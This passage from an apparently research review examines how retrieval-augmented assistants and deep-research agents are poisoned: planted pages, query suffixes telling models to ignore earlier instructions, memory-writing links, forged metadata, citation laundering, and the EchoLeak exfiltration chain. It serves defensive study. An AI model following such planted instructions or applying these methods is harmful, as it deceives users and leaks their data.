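Counting only from the first citation overstates how well the attack worked. If the trial's 1,004 responses were spread evenly over the topics, the citation rates for the whole week were about 39%, 9% and 5%.

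The real debate did worst, as we would expect if existing coverage protects an answer. The keyboard also did poorly, although nobody had written about it before. People have written a great deal about other ergonomic keyboards, so a question about which one to buy already has plenty of genuine answers. The number of competing answers may therefore matter more than whether the product's name is new. This is only a guess, because the three topics differ in many ways, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated a cause.

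Competition from genuine sources does not always protect against planted pages, as a study of deep-research agents shows. These agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran three open agents on 176 questions about 11 subjects, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The agents also kept retrieving the same few pages when the wording of the question changed. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions.

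An attacker can therefore find a page that agents often read and add a comment to it. The researchers simulated this instead of changing any live page. Their software intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added about 13 words recommending something that doesn't exist whenever the chosen page appeared. When asked about Mexican food near Austin, one agent wrote a report that praised an invented restaurant alongside real ones.

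The chosen page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent, and 22% to 37% of all reports mentioned the invented item. Among runs in which the page came up, 38% to 51% of reports mentioned it. The simulation favours the attacker by always putting the added words in the short extract shown in search results, whereas a real search engine might choose other words from the page. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. Between 18% and 31% of reports still mentioned the invented item, but the researchers had altered three pages per subject instead of one. All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and a stronger one might reject the added text more often.

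These searches returned plenty of genuine restaurant reviews, but none contained a warning that the invented restaurant was fake, and a list of recommendations can always include one more. This fits the laboratory results on false passages, where accurate passages helped when they led to the correct answer but did little when they were merely on the subject. For example, a regulator's notice gives a parent asking whether a car seat has been recalled more protection than any number of honest reviews give a parent asking for the five best car seats.

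When the chosen page came up, the agents mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company 45% to 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies.

### From an answer to a misled reader

The number of people a planted page misleads depends on how many ask the question, how often the answer repeats the false claim and how many readers believe it. These experiments measured only how often the answers repeated planted material. Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had already persuaded the user to ask. Liu and colleagues looked for citations and markers in the answers but did not study whether anyone would believe the answers. Hardly anyone except the researchers is likely to have asked about the photography project, so probably nobody was misled despite the 58% citation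 rate.

For the same ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues avoided health, finance, politics and public safety, where a false answer could do the most harm. Products may handle questions on these topics more carefully. Zhang and colleagues' simulation offers some evidence on health. They asked one agent 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, and 46 of its reports (10%) recommended a compound that does not exist.

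People appear to attempt this outside research. After an early version of that paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements recognised that they were already a target and changed their rules. Guerra and colleagues also cite an observational study by Alyukov and colleagues, which attributed chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids rather than a flood of propaganda. None of this evidence measures how many readers came away with a false belief. The companies that run the products could estimate from their logs how often people ask the affected questions, but Liu and colleagues note that these logs are not public.

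### Optimisation or manipulation?

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing and placing content so that AI search products cite it. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies offering it or closely related services, with advertised entry prices as low as $280 a year. The researchers did not verify the results the companies advertise.

Publishers have good reason to optimise their pages for AI search, because readers who get their answers from an assistant are unlikely to see a page it never cites. Much of the usual advice also makes pages better. A car-seat maker that puts the model number and recall date in the first sentence helps both the search software and parents. Honest optimisation can also fill data voids. If parents search for "seat buckle sticking" but the regulator's notice uses only the term "harness retention defect", a plainly worded page from the regulator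 makes an assistant less likely to rely on somebody else's page.

But some of the same companies also sell planted posts. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote an invented imaging technique, posing as researchers who wanted attention for a new publication. Within 28 minutes, the company had put 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously written about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. The purchase took little effort from the customer, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such services succeed.

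The style of a page doesn't separate these cases, because both kinds of publisher want clear headings and plenty of figures. It matters more whether the claim is true and whether readers can tell who is making it. Even accurate claims can mislead readers about how many people independently make them. If the car-seat maker pays for 13 posts by apparent strangers, each accurately praising the seat's buckle, the assistant may report that many parents like the buckle when all the praise came from the maker.

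A search company has trouble applying this test because it can see the posts but not the payment behind them. It could exclude sites where anyone can publish, but that would also discard honest first-hand accounts. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites for one agent, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, so it may not show what the reports lost.

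Guerra and colleagues point out that new research, minority views and niche hobbies also have few sources, and that telling them apart from a planted story may take human judgement. Liu and colleagues propose looking for groups of nearly identical posts that appear on several sites at about the same time, and for new pages that assistants cite unusually quickly. Nobody has measured how many false alarms this would cause. For example, an urgent recall notice would look much the same, because shops and news sites copy it almost word for word within the hour.

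## Manipulated queries

The attackers described so far wrote pages to match questions users might ask. An attacker who can change the query has an easier task, because the page has to match only the words the attacker added.

### Who writes the query

When a parent asks an assistant "Is there a recall on this car seat?", the query that reaches the retriever may include text the parent didn't write. The parent may have pasted in an instruction that a stranger shared online, or a link may have filled in the whole prompt. A browser plugin may add text before the prompt reaches the assistant, and the assistant may add notes it has kept about the user from earlier conversations (its memory). A model may then rewrite the result or plan several searches from it. In automated fact-checking, whoever wrote the claim also writes part of the query. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*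 (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that paraphrase a claim so that the checking system looks for different evidence.

Query manipulation changes what the system looks up in a way the user did not intend. If a parent asks about a seat's recalls and the system searches for reviews instead, that is query manipulation, even if the cause is a fault in the rewriting software rather than an attack. A parent who asks the leading question "Why is this seat the safest?" will probably get pages that praise it, but this is not manipulation because the parent chose the question. The same is true of someone who reads a forum post about an invented supplement and decides to look it up.

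Whether a query counts as manipulated depends on whether the user intended the effect on the search. A user can knowingly paste in an instruction without realising that it changes which documents the system retrieves.

### A helpful instruction with a hidden effect

Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *AIP*, describe an attack that uses such an instruction. The attacker posts it on a site such as GitHub or Reddit, where people share prompts and reuse them with little checking. The instruction might be to suggest good-value medicines. The attacker also plants five documents in the corpus. When a user adds the instruction to a question about parasites, the retriever returns the planted documents, which recommend the attacker's chosen drug. When a user adds it to a question about kidney disease, the retriever returns ordinary documents, so users have no obvious reason to stop using the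 instruction.

The instruction and the planted documents share a short phrase that is rare in genuine documents but reads naturally. The attacker prepares them in three stages:

1. A language model proposes the phrase and works it into the instruction and the documents. Software rejects versions that read badly or stray from the instruction's original meaning.
2. The model rewords the target question, and software keeps only wordings that differ enough from those already collected.
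3. A genetic algorithm swaps synonyms in the instruction and the documents, keeps the combinations that score best, and repeats the process.

The score in the last stage is

**λ₁ · s(T, P) − λ₂ · s(T, G) + λ₃ · s(O, G)**

where *T* is the set of target questions with the instruction attached, *O* is a set of other questions with the instruction attached, *P* is the planted documents, *G* is a sample of genuine documents and *s* is average similarity. The weights *λ₁*, *λ₂* and *λ₃* set the balance between the three aims. The first term promotes the planted documents, the second pushes genuine documents away from the target questions, and the third keeps the instruction useful for everything else.

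The table shows how often the attack produced the answer the attacker wanted, and how often the system answered other questions correctly.

| Collection | Attack success | Success without stage 3 | Other questions correct, with the instruction | Other questions correct, before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 95% | 71% | 60% | 44% |
| Amazon products | 92% | 41% | 44% | 38% |
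| Films | 94% | 71% | 40% | 35% |

The gain in the last two columns probably came from replacing keywords such as "cost-effective", which were all the questions contained before the attack, with a fuller instruction. It is therefore not evidence that the attack improved the system. Accuracy was low both before and after the attack.

The experiments do not separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the documents. The closest comparison is with PoisonedRAG documents, which lack the shared phrase and succeeded 5% to 67% of the time, depending on the collection. The instruction alone would be very unlikely to produce the attacker's answer unless the corpus already contained pages recommending that drug.

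The attack weakened only gradually as more words of the instruction were changed. With five words changed at random, it still succeeded 76% of the time on the medical questions. The user's own wording could matter more. The attack sometimes failed when the user asked about a "parasite issue" instead of a "parasite infection", or for "medicine" instead of "medication".

The test sets were probably small, because many of the reported percentages are multiples of 1/21. Chaturvedi and colleagues also had a language model adapt the collections to suit their instructions, and did not ask people whether the instructions looked suspicious.

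### A suffix on every question

In *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), software adds words to the query without the user's knowledge. The paper assumes that the attacker controls a plugin, proxy or other program that handles questions on their way to the retriever, and can also plant a few passages. Some earlier attacks also add to the query. For example, GGPP, which Xu and colleagues classify as query manipulation, adds optimised tokens that make the retriever return false documents. Unlike the PIDP attacker, the GGPP attacker has to know the user's question.

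The attacker picks a target question, such as who directed the film *Inception*, and a false answer, such as Michael Bay. As in PoisonedRAG, each planted passage opens with the target question and then supports the false answer. The attacker's program adds the same suffix to every user's query. The suffix contains text that makes the original task look finished, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, and the target question. The target question moves the query's embedding towards the planted passages, so the retriever returns them. The instruction then leads the model to answer the attacker's question instead of the user's.

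The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the models tested, with five planted passages and five retrieved.

| What the attacker used | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, no retrieval (loose measure) | 0% | 4–74% | 0% |
| Suffix, clean corpus (loose measure) | 2–90% | 0–98% | 2–96% |
| Planted passages from another attack, no suffix | 0% | 4–8% | 0% |
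| Suffix and planted passages | 96–100% | 97–100% | 89–99% |

The loose measure counts any response that contains a significant word from the target question. The first two rows therefore show that the suffix alone can change the subject of some models' responses, especially when it also changes what the system retrieves, but not that it can produce the false answer. The third row uses passages that another research team designed for a different attack, so it does not test PIDP's own passages without the suffix. Those passages would probably do little alone, because most users' questions have nothing to do with the target question.

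PIDP needs far fewer passages than PoisonedRAG because the same five passages work for every user's question. Two were enough for a success rate above 95% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On MS-MARCO, the attack succeeded about 30% of the time with one passage and more than 90% of the time with five.

These rates overstate the danger in some ways. Wang and colleagues used only one target question per collection and a prompt with no protection against injected instructions. Some models outside the main comparison refused to give the attacker's answer. The attack also counts as successful even if the answer makes no sense to the user. A parent who asks about a recall and gets "Michael Bay" will know that something is wrong. To deceive users, the attacker would need a target question close to the ones they ask, which is easier on an assistant that handles only one subject. And an attacker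 who controls a proxy may be able to alter the answer without planting anything.

### Links that write to memory

Businesses already use links to add instructions to people's prompts. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks the assistant to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that as a memory, it can affect conversations weeks later.

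Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts contained instructions to store whole passages of marketing copy. The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including a package called CiteMET, that promoters advertise as a way to get cited more often.

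These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many later answers changed. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its Copilot assistant. The sample consists of links from email, so it gives little idea of how common the buttons are on the web.

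If the model that writes the search queries can read the memory, a saved entry may lead it to add the company's name or search the company's site first. A parent who once clicked a car-seat shop's button might then ask about a recall and get results mostly from the shop. If only the model that writes the answer can read the memory, the search stays the same, but the model may give the shop's pages more weight. Only the first case is query manipulation, and Microsoft's post does not distinguish between the two.

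Microsoft advises users to check where such links lead, review their assistant's saved memories, and delete any they don't recognise. This advice helps only people who suspect a problem. An assistant could also ask for confirmation before saving anything from a prompt that a link filled in, and show which site the link came from.

### When a page suggests the next search

An agent that searches repeatedly gives website owners another way to influence its queries. The attacker in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) prepares pages for both the user's question and the follow-up searches the agent is likely to make. Wei and colleagues describe Fact2Fiction, which plants evidence to match how a fact-checking agent breaks a claim into parts.

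A page can also supply the agent's follow-up search. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, identify a trust boundary where text the agent has read begins to determine what it looks up next. They describe KidnapRAG, which uses three kinds of document. One matches the user's question and attracts the first search, another leads the agent to rewrite its query, and a third supplies the false evidence that the new query finds. The false evidence does not have to match the user's question. *EcoGEO* (2026) describes a milder version for product recommendations, in which an entry page leads the agent to supporting pages that describe the product consistently.

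More searching can dilute the influence of a single planted page by adding many genuine ones, which may partly explain why PoisonedRAG did worse against an agent. But if the planted page changes the agent's plan, later searches bring in more of the attacker's material.

Luo and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, which they call agenda seeding. The attacker's pages introduce an invented measure for comparing products but contain no instructions. In the car-seat example, a page might claim that experts now compare seats by their "buckle fatigue score". An agent that accepts this claim will look up the score for each seat, and may find it only on pages the attacker wrote. The attacker has created a data void and given the agent a reason to search in it, so nobody has to persuade the parent to ask about the score.

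Across 3,520 research runs in an offline sandbox, agenda seeding made the attacker's product the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Optimising pages for AI search and hiding instructions in them had almost no effect with the same budget. Luo and colleagues found no published study that tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial research product, so the risk to those products is unknown.

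### Checking what the system looked up

The simplest defense is to show users the query that the retriever received, not the one they typed. This would expose a PIDP suffix or a shop's name that came from a saved memory. It would do little against AIP, because the user has already seen the instruction and thinks it is helpful. A research agent may also run hundreds of searches, and few people would read them all. The display could instead highlight search terms that did not come from the user and show where each one came from.

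The system could also search for the user's original wording alongside the rewritten query. If the rewriting dropped the word "recall", the original search could still find the regulator's notice. For PIDP, the system would need a copy of the question from before the attacker's program changed it. For AIP, it would have to search for the question without the shared instruction. Merging the two result lists by reciprocal-rank fusion would lower the rank of passages that match only the added words. But it would also lower a recall notice that only the original search finds, so an operator might reserve some of the top-k places for that search.

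This second search has limits. In a conversation, the user's latest message may be "Has anyone recalled it?", which won't work as a query until a model adds the name of the seat. Some planted documents also match many wordings. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports that the system still retrieved documents written for one version of a question when the researchers reworded it in five ways. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest searching with several paraphrases and treating documents that keep appearing while others change as possible signs of an attack. They did not test this, and a genuine recall notice should keep appearing too. Comparing results with and without the shared instruction would be a more direct test.

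The equivalent defence for agents is to keep retrieved text from determining later queries. One method requires each follow-up query to stay close in meaning to the user's question. In FORGE, a study of attacks on agents' plans, Luo and colleagues report that this method cut the infection rate from 38.5% to 18.3%, though the test covered only 10 queries. The method failed against agenda seeding, probably because a query about a new way to compare car seats is still close in meaning to a user's question about car seats. They also propose provenance tagging, which did not reduce report quality, but attackers could get round it by placing their bait on several sites.

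A stricter design fixes the whole plan before the agent reads anything. Luo and colleagues argue that this suits research badly, because a research agent has to follow up what it finds to be useful. The restriction matters much less for a narrow question. To check for a recall, an assistant needs only the seat's model number and the regulator's database, so the pages it reads don't have to influence the search.

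## False dates, sources, captions and citations

An assistant that checks for recalls only in the regulator's database has to identify which passages came from the regulator. It uses metadata to do this, and an attacker may be able to forge the metadata without changing the passage.

### Claimed and verified metadata

Some metadata, such as the name in an author field or the date at the top of a page, is only a claim by the document's author. Other metadata comes from the system's own records, such as the web address it downloaded a page from, the account that uploaded a file, or the time the file arrived. An attacker has to break into the site, take over the account or tamper with the indexing software to falsify these records.

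Verified provenance doesn't show that a passage is true. If a regulator prints the wrong model number in a recall notice, provenance shows only that the error came from the regulator. A passage can also be true even though its stated source is false, as when a blogger copies a genuine recall notice and puts the regulator's name at the top.

Filters, freshness rules and access controls use metadata to determine which passages can reach the model. Metadata included in the context may also affect how much weight the model gives each passage.

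### Dates and captions that affect selection

Publishers can often reset a page's date with a trivial edit, which helps the page in search engines that favour recent material. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models used as rerankers also favour recent material. For each of 129 questions, a model ranked 100 passages, then ranked them again after the researchers added an invented publication date to each. The passage ranked lowest the first time was dated 2025 and each one above it a year earlier, so the top passage was dated 1926.

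The seven models made the top ten 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, a small shift compared with the 90 years that sorting purely by date would have produced, although one passage moved 95 places. Some of the shift may be noise, because the highest-ranked passages had the oldest dates and any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer. The researchers report no comparison run with neutral text in place of the dates.

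In a second test, four open models chose between pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and the models reversed 9% to 25% of their choices. Larger models were generally less affected. All the models in both tests are from the GPT-4o generation or earlier. Preferring newer text is sometimes correct, since the latest recall notice should replace an older one, but a reranker can't verify that the date is genuine.

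Captions can have a larger effect because, in systems that search images, the retriever scores the caption along with the picture. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, describe MM-MEPA, an attack for places where outsiders can edit or add captions but not alter the images, such as some shopping sites and news archives. They assume that the system scores each entry as

**s(q, I, t) = α · sim(E(q), E(I)) + (1 − α) · sim(E(q), E(t))**

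where *q* is the question, *I* is the image, *t* is its caption and *α* sets the weight of each part. The attacker can only change the second part. A language model writes several captions containing the false claim. Software discards any that are too dissimilar to the image, because a consistency check might catch them, and keeps the one closest to the question.

The researchers added one poisoned caption per question. The system retrieved one result for each of 230 questions from MultimodalQA and two for each of 2,511 from WebQA. The ranges in the last column cover two answering models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, both from 2023.

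| Collection and retriever | Correct image retrieved, before and after | Poisoned caption retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 97%, 57% | 40% | 40–50% |
| MultimodalQA, FLAVA | 69%, 44% | 38% | 37–48% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 98%, 56% | 44% | 40–53% |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 15%, 1% | 87% | 73–92% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66%, 53% | 89% | 52–65% |
| WebQA, FLAVA | 68%, 54% | 89% | 52–64% |
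| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 79%, 65% | 94% | 55–67% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 16%, 14% | 11% | 24–25% |

The highest success rate comes from a retriever that rarely found the correct image even without an attack, so the poisoned caption had little competition. The last column probably also overstates success, because Edemacu and Shokri counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared in the poisoned caption. Some of those matches must be coincidences, since in six of the 16 combinations the attack succeeded more often than the retriever returned that caption. The fall in correct answers is better evidence. Accuracy fell by 12 to 27 percentage points on MultimodalQA and by 30 to 33 on WebQA, except with SigLIP, where it fell by 4 to 5.

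Rewording the questions made little difference. Comparing captions with images didn't help either, because the poisoned captions matched the images about as well as genuine ones did. A picture often can't show whether its caption is true. A photograph of a car seat, for example, fits the captions "covered by the recall" and "not covered by the recall" equally well.

### Labels that affect the model's judgement

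*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an early study, suggested that signs of credibility had little influence on models' answers. It gave models two web extracts that disagreed on a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which one the answer agreed with. Models were much more likely to agree with an extract if it had an added line saying that the text was about the question. Scientific references and a confident tone made no difference or made agreement less likely. The models saw no web addresses or publication dates, so the study tested wording rather than metadata. The extracts a model rated as convincing were often not the ones it followed, so asking a model to grade its sources may reveal little about what influences it.

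Apparent authority mattered more in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, a study of deep-research agents by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026). The researchers chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a language model write documents supporting it. The documents came in four styles and carried the names of institutions with high, medium or low apparent authority. The researchers gave agents three of these documents per task and counted the final reports that endorsed the false conclusion. Without the documents, none of the open agents' reports endorsed it.

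| Documents supplied | Two open agents, average over three models | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61% | 54% |
| Paper, medium authority | 58% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46% | 8% |
| Blog, high authority | 53% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 38% | 28% |

Both the institution and the style affected the results, but a language model wrote each version separately, so the versions differed in more than their labels. A model also generated the institutions' names, and a real regulator's name might have more effect. Gemini received the documents through its interface for users' own files, and it may give such files more weight than web pages.

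When writing reports, the open agents still endorsed nearly half of the false conclusions from low-authority sources. Yet the three language models behind these agents had each classified every one of the documents as misleading when asked only to check it with a search tool. Instructing one of the agents to treat retrieved information as unverified until corroborated lowered its endorsement rate from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

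The way a system delivers a claim might also give it authority. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) planted a wrong colour code for an invented item in a conversation, then asked Claude Opus 5 for the item's code. The model repeated the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when it came from a tool, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder reran the test. It never repeated the code when it came from an earlier assistant message. In a third test, Bronder told the model to inspect both a tool result and a plain-text record. The model followed the wrong code in all 60 trials when it was in the plain text, and in 57 of 60 when it was in the tool result. Being told to use a record seems to have mattered more than whether a tool supplied it.

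Bronder also tried adding fields to the tool result, including one that marked it as unchecked. The model still repeated the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was correct, it gave the right code in 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the added fields. In a separate run, the model could look up the correct code with another tool, and it did so in all 144 trials and never gave a wrong answer. These tests cover one model and one artificial task in which nothing contradicted the planted code, so following it was not unreasonable. They still give operators reason not to assume that a warning label will protect the answer.

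### A planted page labelled "regulator, latest notice"

Suppose an attacker plants a page saying the car-seat recall has ended. The page scores 0.76. With no filters, the assistant reads the regulator's notice (A, 0.82), the maker's notice (B, 0.78) and the planted page, so two official notices contradict the false claim.

Suppose the operator adds two sensible rules for recall questions. The system admits only pages from the regulator, and if there are several, it keeps the newest. The attacker labels the page "regulator, latest notice". The table compares a system that itself records who published the page with one that copies the label from the page.

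| Step | System records the publisher | System copies the page's label |
|---|---|---|
| Admit only the regulator's pages | Only A passes | A and the planted page pass |
| Keep the newest | A stays | The planted page stays and A drops out |
| Answer | The recall is in force | The recall has ended |
| Citation shown to the parent | "Regulator", linked to A | "Regulator", linked to the planted page |

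Because of the copied label, the rules meant to protect the parent remove both genuine notices. The model then has nothing to compare the false claim with, and the citation makes the answer look official.

### Permission to read and permission to write

Companies already attach access labels to their files, but the labels mostly control who may read each file. With a strict read filter, an assistant won't show the payroll to a junior employee, but it can still show a director a document that the junior employee wrote.

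In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied this second problem in Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that searches a company's files. In their example, a saleswoman writes a false sales report and shares it with a director, who then asks Copilot about sales. This breaks no access rule, because she may share her own files and he may read them. But those permissions don't show that she has the authority to report the division's results.

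The attack failed when the false report contained only false figures, because Copilot presented it alongside the genuine report, with links to both, which gave the director reason to be suspicious. When the false report also contained a statement that it took precedence over other documents, Copilot left out the genuine report and the attack worked. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested the 2024 version of Copilot, and Microsoft may have since changed how Copilot handles such text.

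Assistants that automate office work need permission to write files, and the files they write can erase the evidence of where a claim came from. If a director saves Copilot's summary of a false report, the next search may find the same figures in a file under the director's name. The author field is accurate, but the claim now appears to come from someone more senior than the report's author. To preserve the claim's real origin, the system would have to record which files the assistant used to write the summary.

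### Securing the labels

The simplest remedy is to let only the ingestion system, the software that adds documents to the index, set the labels used for filtering. It can store the name and date the author claims in separate fields that filters don't use. This would have excluded the planted page, because the ingestion system would have recorded an unknown web address.

The system needs to label the parts of a document separately if different people can write them. A photograph may come from a trusted library while a stranger supplied its caption, and a regulator's page may include public comments. One label for the regulator's whole page would give the comments the regulator's authority. Even an accurate arrival time shows only when the system received a file, not when somebody wrote it, and an accurate account name doesn't show whether the account's owner was using it. RoyChowdhury and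 colleagues note that stricter systems for tracking information flow exist, but that companies haven't adopted them because of the work of managing labels.

With signed provenance, the publisher digitally signs a document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing even one character makes the check fail. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly that text, which is useful when documents pass through sites the operator doesn't control. It can't show that the text is true, that nobody stole the key, or that the document is still current. Last year's "no recalls" notice would still have a valid signature after a recall this year. The signature also normally covers the whole document, so it doesn't prevent a passage from losing an important qualification when the software splits the text. If many useful sources don't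 sign their pages, an operator who requires signatures will lose good evidence.

An operator can also keep separate indexes according to who may write to them. The regulator's notices would go in one index and public pages in another, with some of the top-k places reserved for the notices. An attacker could not crowd the notices out of those places by publishing more pages. This wouldn't help against a dishonest insider who can write to the protected index. In the sales example, the company would need an index that only the managers responsible for the figures could write to, instead of one open to all its staff.

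Separate indexes also don't control what the model does once passages from both are in its context. Results from Bronder and from Zhu and colleagues suggest that low-authority labels are weak protection at that stage. For a recall question, it would be safer for software to leave out the public index whenever the protected one has an answer. None of these studies tested signatures or separate indexes, so the case for them rests on how they work rather than on measured results.

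### Citations to the wrong source

A citation is metadata that the system attaches to its own answer. Users may assume that the answer came from the cited source, but the model usually generates the citation in the same way as the rest of its text. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this, which it calls citation laundering. The attacker controls one document and tries to make the model give a false answer while citing a trusted source that does not support it.

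The attacker prepares a false passage much as in PoisonedRAG, but tests it on the target model alongside the genuine sources. The attacker then adds a sentence that, rather than giving the model an instruction, claims that the trusted source confirms the answer. In each test, the model received the attacker's document and two genuine sources containing the evidence for the correct answer. The table shows results for 100 questions from MultimodalQA.

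| Model | Cites the trusted source, no attack | False answer, under attack | False answer citing the trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% |

Getting a model to give a false answer was much easier than controlling which source it cited. Guo concludes that the models most inclined to cite are the most vulnerable, but the table only partly supports this. A model that never cites can't attach a trusted citation to a false answer, but Qwen3-8B cited more often than Gemma and was harder to exploit. When Guo used an explicit instruction instead, Gemma gave the false answer with the trusted citation 84% of the time.

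The test conditions also favor the attacker. The added sentence has to name the label that the system will give the trusted source, which a real attacker would have to guess. Guo also put that source second, a position the models tended to cite, while a real attacker could influence the order only indirectly. All six models are small and have open weights.

An obvious defence is to check that each cited source supports the claim. When Guo had another language model do this, it rejected most of the laundered citations, but also 59% of the citations in ordinary answers. Guo objects that such a check can't tell laundering from an honest citation error, because it examines only the cited source. This matters little to users, since a claim shouldn't carry an unsupported citation in either case, and the false alarms are a bigger problem. Even a perfect check would pass an answer that accurately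 cites a false page.

Guo's own defence looks for the source that influenced the answer most. The system runs the model again with each source removed in turn and computes

**gap = maxᵢ Δᵢ − Δ_b**

where *Δᵢ* measures how much the probabilities of the words in the answer change without source *i*, and *b* is the cited source. The gap is zero if the cited source had the most influence. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the system removes the most influential source and asks for a new answer.

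On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this defence cut laundering from 13% to 7%, with false alarms on 15% of the answers that cited a source. The attacker's document was the main influence in only 5 of the 13 laundered answers, which limits what the defence can catch. It also needs access to the model's word probabilities and, with three sources, four runs for every answer. An adaptive attacker who quoted the trusted source, which increased that source's influence, raised laundering to 21% without the defence and 12% with it. On models that cite more heavily, the gap was often large in ordinary answers too, and the settings that could still detect laundering gave false alarms 28% to 45% of the time.

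## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Suppose a page about the car seat contains white text on a white background, directing AI assistants to recommend a particular shop. Unlike false evidence, which changes what a model believes, this text makes no claim about the seat and is meant to change what the model does. If the model recommends the shop because of it, this is indirect prompt injection, because the model has followed an instruction from someone with no authority to give it.

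In direct injection, a user types instructions meant to override the developer's. Rijo's *Explaining prompt injection* (2026) dates the term "prompt injection" to September 2022. Five months later, Kai Greshake and five co-authors described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argued that applications that retrieve arbitrary text let attackers affect users remotely, and demonstrated this on applications they had built and on live systems such as Bing Chat.

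This is the only one of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues place mainly at the stage after retrieval. They classify papers by where the attacker first acts, so they put most papers on hidden instructions under corpus poisoning, and the low count doesn't mean that such attacks are rare.

### Evidence or instruction?

Some sentences are hard to classify as either evidence or instructions. Suppose a page says "Readers should call this number to check their seat." An assistant that passes this on and names the source is doing its job, though the page is false evidence if the number belongs to a fraudster. But if the assistant can make phone calls and calls the number itself because of the page, it has followed a stranger's instruction.

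An assistant is meant to follow some retrieved documents, such as policies. If a shop's returns policy requires a manager to approve refunds above £100, the assistant should ask for approval. A rule that it must never follow retrieved text would break some useful systems. But the operator gave the policy authority only over refunds, so a line in it about sending customers' addresses to an outside firm would exceed that authority. A customer who pastes an invented policy into a complaint has no authority over refunds. The operator has to decide what each document may govern and who may edit it.

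Retrieved text can make a model set aside a genuine recall notice through a claim, which may be true or false, such as "Other sources on this topic are outdated", or through an instruction, such as "Disregard the other sources". Training a model to ignore commands targets only the instruction. CorruptRAG, the attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, relies on claims.

### Two hurdles

Hidden instructions work because the model reads instructions and passages as one stream of text, as David C explained. Markers around the passages don't change this, because they are tokens too. Training a model to rank the developer's instructions above retrieved text gives it what Rijo calls "a preference, not a partition". OpenAI has accepted that some of these attacks may never be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

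In a RAG system, a hidden instruction has to clear two hurdles:

**P(success) = P(retrieved) · P(followed | retrieved)**

The last term is the probability that the model follows the instruction once it is in the context. PoisonedRAG has to meet two similar conditions, but a false claim is useful only for questions on its subject. An instruction can work whatever the user asked, so the attacker can target any question that people ask often. Suppose a planted document reaches the context for 10% of the questions a company's staff ask, and the model follows its instruction 2% of those times. The attack then succeeds about once in 500 questions. If the staff ask thousands of questions a day, this would happen regularly, though any one employee might never see it.

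### EchoLeak

The security firm Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's emails, files and chats. Its researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and Ravia (2025) describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. In outline, the attack had five steps:

1. An outsider emails an employee. The email reads like directions to the employee and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions misses it.
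2. The email becomes part of the material that Copilot can search. It is long and covers many routine office subjects, so different parts of it match different questions.
3. The employee asks Copilot about one of those subjects. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with internal material.
4. The model follows the directions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and puts it into a web address in the answer, as if the address led to an image.
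5. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker.
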